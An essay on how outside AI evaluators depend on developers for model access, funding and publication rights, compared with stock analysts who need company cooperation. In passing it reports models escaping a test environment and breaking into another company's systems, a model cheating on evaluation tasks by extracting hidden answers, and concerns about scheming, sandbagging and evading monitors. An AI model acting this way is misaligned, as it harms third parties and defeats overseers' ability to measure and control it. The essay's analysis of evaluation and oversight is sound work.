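# The independence of AI evaluators who depend on developers for access

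## What do outside AI evaluators need from developers?

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's AI models or examine how the company manages their risks. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few others that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents; Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting "scheming", where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions; and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

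Developers also test their own models, usually with far more information than outside evaluators have. Outside evaluators bring different methods and have less to gain from a model's release. Their judgement is most useful when they are independent, which here means they can reach and publish a finding without suffering a loss if the developer dislikes it. Independence is hard to achieve because evaluators get most of what their work requires from the developer they are examining.

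### Four kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as carry out AI research unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. In a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, including some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

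In a safeguard test, the evaluator acts as an attacker and tries to get past the model's refusals and filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists techniques such as prompts that bypass safety training, long conversations that gradually weaken the model's limits, and unusual notation for chemical compounds that a filter may miss. Evaluators need the protections switched on for these tests, but often want them off when testing capabilities, because a refusal hides what the model can do.

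Some evaluators review a developer's report arguing that its models pose little risk, and check whether the evidence supports the argument. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that working from documents has a weakness, because they describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

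Finally, evaluators investigate incidents. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

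### Why testing the public version is not enough

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the results come after the public has it. They may also be misleading. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a public model's guardrails can hide the full extent of its abilities, and that query caps may leave an evaluator with too few results for sound statistics.

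Some risks never show up in the public version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this reason against testing only the final version, even before release. Developers use their models internally, often long before the public can, and a model could do serious damage at that stage. The risk also depends on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Hugging Face incident arose well before there was a final version to test.

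### What only the developer can supply

Outside evaluators need access to the unreleased model, preferably in several snapshots from different points in training. To test its capabilities, they also need a version without the usual safeguards. Developers call a model that answers any request, even a harmful one, "helpful-only".

Evaluators also need the model's raw reasoning, or "chain of thought", which is the text it generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how access to this text let outside assessors identify cases of scheming or "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test) that might not be visible in the answers alone.

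Internal records can matter as much as the model. They include the developer's own test results, logs of what its AI agents have done, incident reports and details of the training data. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

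Evaluators also need developers' staff to explain records. They may want interviews, demonstrations and answers to follow-up questions, which take time from people who are also working on products. Testing can be expensive too, because developers charge for model use by the token, a small chunk of text, and long tests of AI agents use a great many. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided it with access and tokens. Some experiments also require infrastructure that few organisations other than the major developers have. For this reason, OpenAI itself ran the experiments on how dangerous someone could make its open-weight model gpt-oss by retraining it, and asked outsiders to review the methods and results.

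Finally, evaluators need enough time for testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, and argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

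Developers have legitimate reasons to limit this access. An outsider can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, controlled interfaces and safeguards from other industries can probably manage these risks. But the developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

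### Three levels of access

The same paper sorts these arrangements into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send queries and read outputs and raw reasoning; use snapshots and helpful-only versions; switch filters on or off | Minimal: topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, the developer's assertions about its own tests, how its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
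| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind each word and the safety filters' responses | Substantial: detailed accounts of the developer's test methods and of the tools the model can use | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter the model's internal calculations; inspect the filters directly | Comprehensive: full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

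At AL1, for example, an evaluator can conclude from the available tasks that a model probably cannot automate AI research. METR reached this kind of conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, using ordinary API access and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It also said that its tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

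With AL2 access, an evaluator can make the firmer claim that the model falls short even after the evaluator has retrained it to bring out hidden ability. With AL3 access, the evaluator could look inside the model for signs that it is underperforming on purpose and, if it found none, conclude that a low score reflects a real limit. The AL3 example is partly hypothetical. Researchers have shown that white-box methods are useful on models whose inner workings are public, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model by January 2026. AL2 access has more precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers filter scores and details of how their safeguards work, which helped the testers locate weaknesses more accurately.

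More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week cannot read a thousand pages of records, and a "backdoor" (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) is very hard to find from the full training data and the model's outputs alone.

The three levels also cover only access to a model and its documentation, while some of the risk lies in how the company operates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. It found the model's misbehaviour overt enough to be mildly reassuring, since OpenAI was evidently catching it. But a later model that appeared to behave better might only have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and METR wrote that no traditional pre-release evaluation could rule this out. Ruling it out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

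Outside evaluators may find more problems if they have employee-like access to internal tools, staff and unreleased models, on terms close to those of the developer's own risk staff. In a first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. I would not expect testing the finished model through an interface to find these.

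### Access, funding and permission to publish

An evaluator can depend on a developer in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

Access is the most basic thing outside evaluators need from developers. A developer doesn't have to invite the same evaluator back for its next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could keep them from being invited again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside four developers, acknowledges that METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies".

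An evaluator depends on a developer for funding when the developer pays for the evaluation, in money or computing credits. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

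Evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements may need the developer's permission to publish. Some agreements give the developer approval over the whole text, while others give it only a redaction right, the contractual right to remove certain information from a public report. Even a redaction right can keep important evidence from readers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal evidence and could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

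That case shows why the word "independence" is too coarse. METR had deep access and reached its own conclusions, but the evidence stayed largely private. Likewise, an evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer in the other two ways. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly argues that the developer controls the terms of an evaluation, whether it only agrees to the evaluation or also commissions and pays for it.

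### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished two kinds of independence, either of which can exist without the other. An examiner is independent in fact if outside pressure does not affect their judgement, and independent in appearance if an outsider who understood the arrangement would see no good reason to suspect such pressure.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation illustrates the gap between independence in fact and independence guaranteed by contract. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR states that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result, and that the two sides had an informal understanding that the review concerned confidentiality. If so, METR was independent in fact, at least in this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public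 information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Conversely, an evaluator whose contract fully protects its independence could still soften its wording in the hope of being invited back.

Rules about evaluator independence mostly concern arrangements, because outsiders cannot observe an evaluator's state of mind. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. Under its conditions, developers should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is very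 hard to achieve, because evaluators have little to evaluate without the developer's model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls the computing, funding and access, and whether the evaluator can publish and continue the work.

### The stock analyst's version of the problem

Finance has a much older example of evaluators who need something from the companies they evaluate. A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank and follows a set of listed companies, the "covered companies". For each one, the analyst publishes earnings forecasts and a recommendation, typically to buy, hold or sell the shares. The main readers are the firm's clients, such as pension funds and other professional investors, though the press often reports the recommendations to the public. Company managers tend to dislike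 a downgrade, which is a change to a less favourable recommendation, such as from buy to hold, because it can push down the share price. If they resent it, they can stop returning the analyst's calls. The analyst wants to keep talking to them because they know how business is going and can explain the published figures, and because clients value an analyst who can get them a meeting with managers.

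Financial analysts, like AI evaluators, need something that the company they examine controls, and readers cannot see whether this affected the findings. The comparison is useful because finance has far more evidence than AI evaluation, which has only a handful of organisations and a few years of reports. Analysts have issued huge numbers of dated forecasts and recommendations, which researchers can check against later earnings and share prices. Regulators have also changed the rules on known dates, so researchers can compare analysts' behaviour before and after.

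AI evaluators are only partly comparable to financial analysts. An analyst whom management ignores can still work from the company's published accounts, whereas an evaluator without pre-release access has no unreleased model to test. On the other hand, an analyst's employer may hope to win banking business from the company the analyst covers, a pressure that a nonprofit evaluator does not face in that form. A company's next earnings figure also soon shows whether the analyst's forecast was accurate, but an evaluator who judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low may never get so clear an answer.

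## On what terms do developers let evaluators in?

Developers and evaluators settle the terms of an outside evaluation by private agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised much deeper access than before and proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then made a similar pledge. The agreements that followed differ a good deal between the two companies and among the evaluators at each.

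### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto the findings. Anthropic can require redactions, but only of sensitive information in categories it has defined in advance.

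Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within one of those categories. This weakens the protection, because the hard cases involve facts that are both commercially sensitive and embarrassing. A short list of categories limits what Anthropic can remove only if Anthropic reads it narrowly.

METR has already published one assessment based on deep access to Anthropic, its November report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing used for training, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic also gave them a private version of its Risk Report.

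The redaction clause for this assessment was broader than the one in the October announcement. METR reports that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, whatever its category. The broader clause may come from an earlier agreement, since METR's staff had started work two months before the announcement. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which showed readers roughly where the gaps were.

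METR's access also depends on Anthropic's continuing goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the first objection still applies, because a ban on vetoing METR's reports does not oblige Anthropic to keep hosting METR.

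Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. These evaluators include Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Accenture's position is odd because Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator in September, a month before announcing METR's access, yet by October only METR had the employee-like access that the role was meant to include. The September announcement said this access would let embedded evaluators watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, was to lead the work, which covers attacks on models, tests of safeguards and assessments of alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends).

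### OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for the work of outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle was that developers should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

OpenAI's agreements with four assessors came on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

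Delaying publication can be reasonable. If an assessor finds a way for an AI agent to escape monitoring, publishing the method before OpenAI has fixed the problem could increase the risk. Security researchers often give software companies time to repair a flaw for the same reason. But a delay also lets the company announce the problem and the repair together, and an assessment is much less useful if it comes out after the company has replaced the model.

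#### Apollo Research

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promises selected public and unreleased models, snapshots from training, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

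Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

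The rules on interviews are stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off during part of a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

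OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. This restriction probably matters more than the rule on publishing. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a problem cannot take it to Apollo without the managers finding out, and that employee may be the only person who knows where to look.

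#### Transluce

The nonprofit research lab Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms:

- **Length and staff.** The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each person whom Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
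- **Access.** Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of which is internal-only, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- **Publication.** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results on internal-only models.
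- **Disputes.** Transluce takes a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these terms because it keeps any risk that arises before release out of the public report. The board committee will still see the results, so Transluce can warn the people who oversee OpenAI even when it cannot warn anyone else.

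Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

#### METR and Goodfire

METR's work at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the run, and can test snapshots of the model, read transcripts of its attempts and examine the monitoring records. Within those limits, METR chooses what to investigate. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, following one that METR and Redwood Research completed earlier in the autumn.

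Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, and will use its methods to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right to me in the sense that OpenAI is the customer. The work may well make models safer, but I wouldn't expect Goodfire to provide an outside opinion of OpenAI.

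#### The gap between the pledge and the agreements

Mowshowitz thinks the four assessors are good choices and their investigations are valuable, but he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

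OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the arrangements, saying that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The list of materials is long compared with those in earlier evaluations, but OpenAI's assessors mostly have to apply for permission to follow a lead into another team's records, which an employee can do without asking.

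The agreements are also short, at six weeks or four months. If OpenAI disliked an assessor's report, it could let the agreement run out and choose someone else for the next round, without having to expel the assessor.

### The older kind of agreement

Before these embedded arrangements, evaluators usually tested a model through an interface and signed a confidentiality agreement. For example, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided model access, a setup guide for its coding software, and updated answers to METR's safety questionnaire.

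OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could block conclusions that drew on non-public information. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and it supported the arrangement as a step forward.

A right to approve a report gives a developer more power than a right to redact it, because the developer can hold up the report just by not answering. A redacted report still comes out, and the evaluator may be able to point out the gaps.

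METR used a different procedure in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The terms vary with the project and with what the developer agreed to each time. They have not improved steadily, since this pilot came before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

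| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 (six staff) | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can redact within set categories and decides what falls in them |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 (six staff, four months) | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring systems; approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
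| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety arguments | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | The internal calculations of models | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |
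| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning, written answers | OpenAI had to approve the whole post |

### Government testers

The two best-known government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also began by testing models that developers chose to share. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed voluntary agreements with the American institute in August 2024.

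OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) show that government and private testers were in similar positions. When asked who had tested its model o3 before release, OpenAI listed the two government institutes alongside METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, a private security testing firm. It had given outside assessors early snapshots of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

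When access is voluntary, a government institute has little recourse if a developer gives it too little time or the wrong version of a model. This weakness became a public issue in April 2026, in a dispute over government evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Transformer covered the dispute under the headline *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Government institutes have a clear advantage because taxpayers fund them. A developer cannot cut their budget, though it can still decline to send them its next model. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help embedded evaluators with money, access and independence. This is welcome, but it means that a company due for evaluation is drafting ideas for how the evaluation should work.

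### Who pays the evaluators

METR has the strictest funding rules of the evaluators discussed here. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations that frontier-company employees make or direct. The UK AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

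METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, for engineering and research as well as evaluations. An evaluator that had to pay for these tokens would have less to spend on staff. METR could presumably buy a good deal of computing with its present funding, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model, because developers do not sell that.

Personal ties are harder to deal with than money. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. In one disclosure, which Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence standards for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic. The field is small, and the people who understand frontier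 models well enough to evaluate them have often worked or socialised with the people who build them. A strict rule against such ties would remove some conflicts, but it would also exclude some of the best evaluators.

Transluce, also a nonprofit, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace.

Another problem is that Apollo has worked closely with OpenAI before. The two have jointly tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and studied how scheming risks change in the later stages of training. In its new role, Apollo may have to judge training methods that it helped to test. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people tend to be less critical of work they contributed to. Apollo also assesses models for the safety documents that developers publish at release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*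 lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered deception, scheming and sabotage. Besides evaluating models, Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

The concern with Goodfire is ownership. Mowshowitz relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence. Still, owners who might sell to OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it that a nonprofit lacks.

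Accenture has the most direct financial tie. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation. Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. A serious finding against Claude would therefore reflect badly on a product Accenture relies on.

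This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is very large and could survive without Anthropic's money, so the firm as a whole may not be dependent on Anthropic, but the team at Faculty whose work Anthropic is funding may be.

### How much of METR's work needs a developer's help

METR's public list of model evaluations gives a rough measure of its dependence on developers' cooperation. The list has 15 entries, from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three, which had no company involvement, all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them without asking the developer.

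The 12 partnerships involve only OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven cover OpenAI's models alone, three cover Anthropic's alone, and two cover both. Google, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens, but none of the 12 partnerships covers their models.

The figures are only a rough guide. The list leaves out METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, as well as its reviews of developers' risk reports and its work inside companies, which depend even more on cooperation. On the other hand, a partnership label does not prove that METR needed the partnership to do the evaluation. METR occasionally tests models after release without involving the developer, and could have done so for some of the 12, though with less information and too late to affect the decision to release. But the list contains no evaluation of a closed model that METR did without the developer's help.

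## Did companies shut out analysts who downgraded them, and did it change what analysts wrote?

An evaluator that relies on a developer's help has a reason not to annoy it, but that doesn't prove that the developer would retaliate or that the evaluator would give in. Finance researchers have studied both questions with companies and the stock analysts who cover them. Companies tended to favour analysts who recommended their shares, most clearly before 2000, though most of the evidence is indirect. The best-regarded analysts seem to have escaped some of the punishment. The effect on what analysts wrote is harder to summarise, because some analysts who slanted their forecasts were also more accurate than their rivals.

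### What analysts stood to lose

Analysts need a company's cooperation to talk to its senior managers. Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) say that investor relations officers, who handle a company's dealings with shareholders and analysts, often control outsiders' access to those managers.

Analysts value these conversations highly. For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*, Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent a survey to 3,341 analysts in January 2013, received 365 replies and interviewed 18 of the respondents. More than half had direct contact at least five times a year with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they covered, and respondents rated private phone calls as the most useful kind of contact. Many companies schedule these calls straight after the public earnings call, with the finance chief speaking to analysts one at a time. The interviewees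 said the calls gave them more detail, a check on their assumptions and a sense of how confident the managers were, but no market-moving secrets. One brokerage brought in an FBI profiler for four hours to teach its staff to tell when managers were lying.

Access also brings in money, because fund managers reward brokerages that can arrange meetings with company executives. "Clients pay a boat load for that access," one analyst said. A company that stops cooperating with an analyst therefore takes away revenue as well as information. About 45% of respondents called their relationships with company managers very important to their pay, compared with 35% for profitable recommendations and 24% for accurate and timely forecasts.

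### Forecast accuracy after a downgrade

Researchers cannot listen to private phone calls between analysts and companies, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for the calls' effects. For about 20,000 recommendations issued from September 1993 to June 2002, they measured how accurate the analyst's forecasts of the company's earnings were, relative to other analysts', before and after the recommendation.

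Comparing analysts with each other matters because some earnings are much harder to predict than others. In an unpredictable year everyone's forecasts get worse, but an analyst with good private information should still come closer than the rest. Management may have become more helpful to an analyst who moves up the accuracy ranking after an upgrade, and less helpful to one who downgrades the same company and doesn't move up as much.

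Chen and Matsumoto found that relative accuracy improved more for analysts who issued favourable recommendations than for those who issued unfavourable ones. Their results on how often analysts issued forecasts alone and how often they did so alongside others were consistent with this. Presumably an analyst with a private source can revise a forecast at any time, while an analyst without one has to wait for the same public news as competitors.

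The gap appeared only before Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect in October 2000. This American rule bars companies from giving important information to selected analysts before the public. The timing is the best reason to think that access caused the gap. If analysts had instead lost interest in companies they downgraded and put less work into their next forecasts, a disclosure rule should not have ended the gap.

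The lack of a gap after the rule is weaker evidence that companies stopped retaliating, because it comes from less than two years of data. More generally, Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) point out that Chen and Matsumoto, like several other researchers, measured access only indirectly. Chen and Matsumoto's data don't show whether a company refused an analyst's call.

The University of Washington, where both researchers worked, quotes Matsumoto as saying that companies could punish analysts by barring them from meetings, cancelling appointments, not returning calls and refusing to answer their questions on conference calls.

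### Who gets to ask questions

The last of these tactics is the easiest to study, because transcripts of earnings calls show who spoke. On these calls, managers present the quarter's results and then choose which analysts may ask questions. Everyone hears the answer, but it may be worth most to the person who asked. For example, an analyst who has spent a month visiting a retailer's shops might ask about unsold stock in one region and learn something that means little to anyone else.

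Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, examined transcripts of American companies' calls from 2002 to 2005, after the disclosure rule took effect. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company took part less afterwards, but only if they were not prestigious. Managers may have thought that ignoring a prestigious analyst would do more harm than answering an awkward question.

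Mayew's results show that favouritism continued in forms that the rule left legal, but they don't prove that managers were responsible for all of it. An analyst with nothing good to say may prefer to keep quiet, and one analyst whom Brown and colleagues interviewed never asked questions on calls because competitors would hear the answers. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) studied why analysts from ethnic minorities speak less on these calls, and found evidence that both the analysts' choices and the managers' mattered. Analysts' own choices less easily explain a drop in participation after a downgrade, though some analysts may stop asking questions once they have made up their minds.

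*Playing Favorites*, a working paper on earnings calls, describes an April 2007 call by Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts covered the company, but it let only a few take part, all with favourable recommendations on its shares. They joked with the chief executive, complimented the company on its quarter and asked hardly any difficult questions. In May 2013 the Seattle Times reported that Amazon had excluded an analyst from the question sessions on its calls. According to *It's Showtime*, a study of analysts' careers, the bank analyst Mike Mayo wrote in 2011 about companies using their control of calls to reward favourable coverage. The study also found that analysts who were among the first two to ask a question tended to do better in the job market, so an analyst whom companies ignore may also find it harder to change employers.

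The choice of questioners can also affect investors. *Casting Conference Calls*, the published version of the research on Sealed Air and other companies, reports that firms which called disproportionately on bullish analysts later had worse earnings surprises and more often had to correct their accounts. An investor who bet against these firms and on those that chose questioners more evenly could have earned up to 1.49% a month more than expected. This suggests that investors hadn't noticed what the companies were doing, because share prices should otherwise have reflected it already. The researchers found similar evidence in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

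### What analysts expected to happen

A threat can influence analysts even if companies rarely carry it out. Brown and colleagues asked half their respondents what would happen if they issued an earnings forecast well below the consensus, and asked the other half the same about a recommendation well below it. Respondents rated how likely each consequence was from 0 to 6. In the table, 5 and 6 count as "very likely" and 0 and 1 as "very unlikely".

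| Consequence | Low forecast: very likely | Low recommendation: very likely | Low recommendation: very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients find the analyst more credible | 21% | 27% | 9% |
| Loss of access to management | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Exclusion from questions on earnings calls | 14% | 15% | 41% |
| Damage to the employer's business with the company | 8% | 13% | 27% |
| Damage to business with clients who own the shares | 6% | 7% | 33% |
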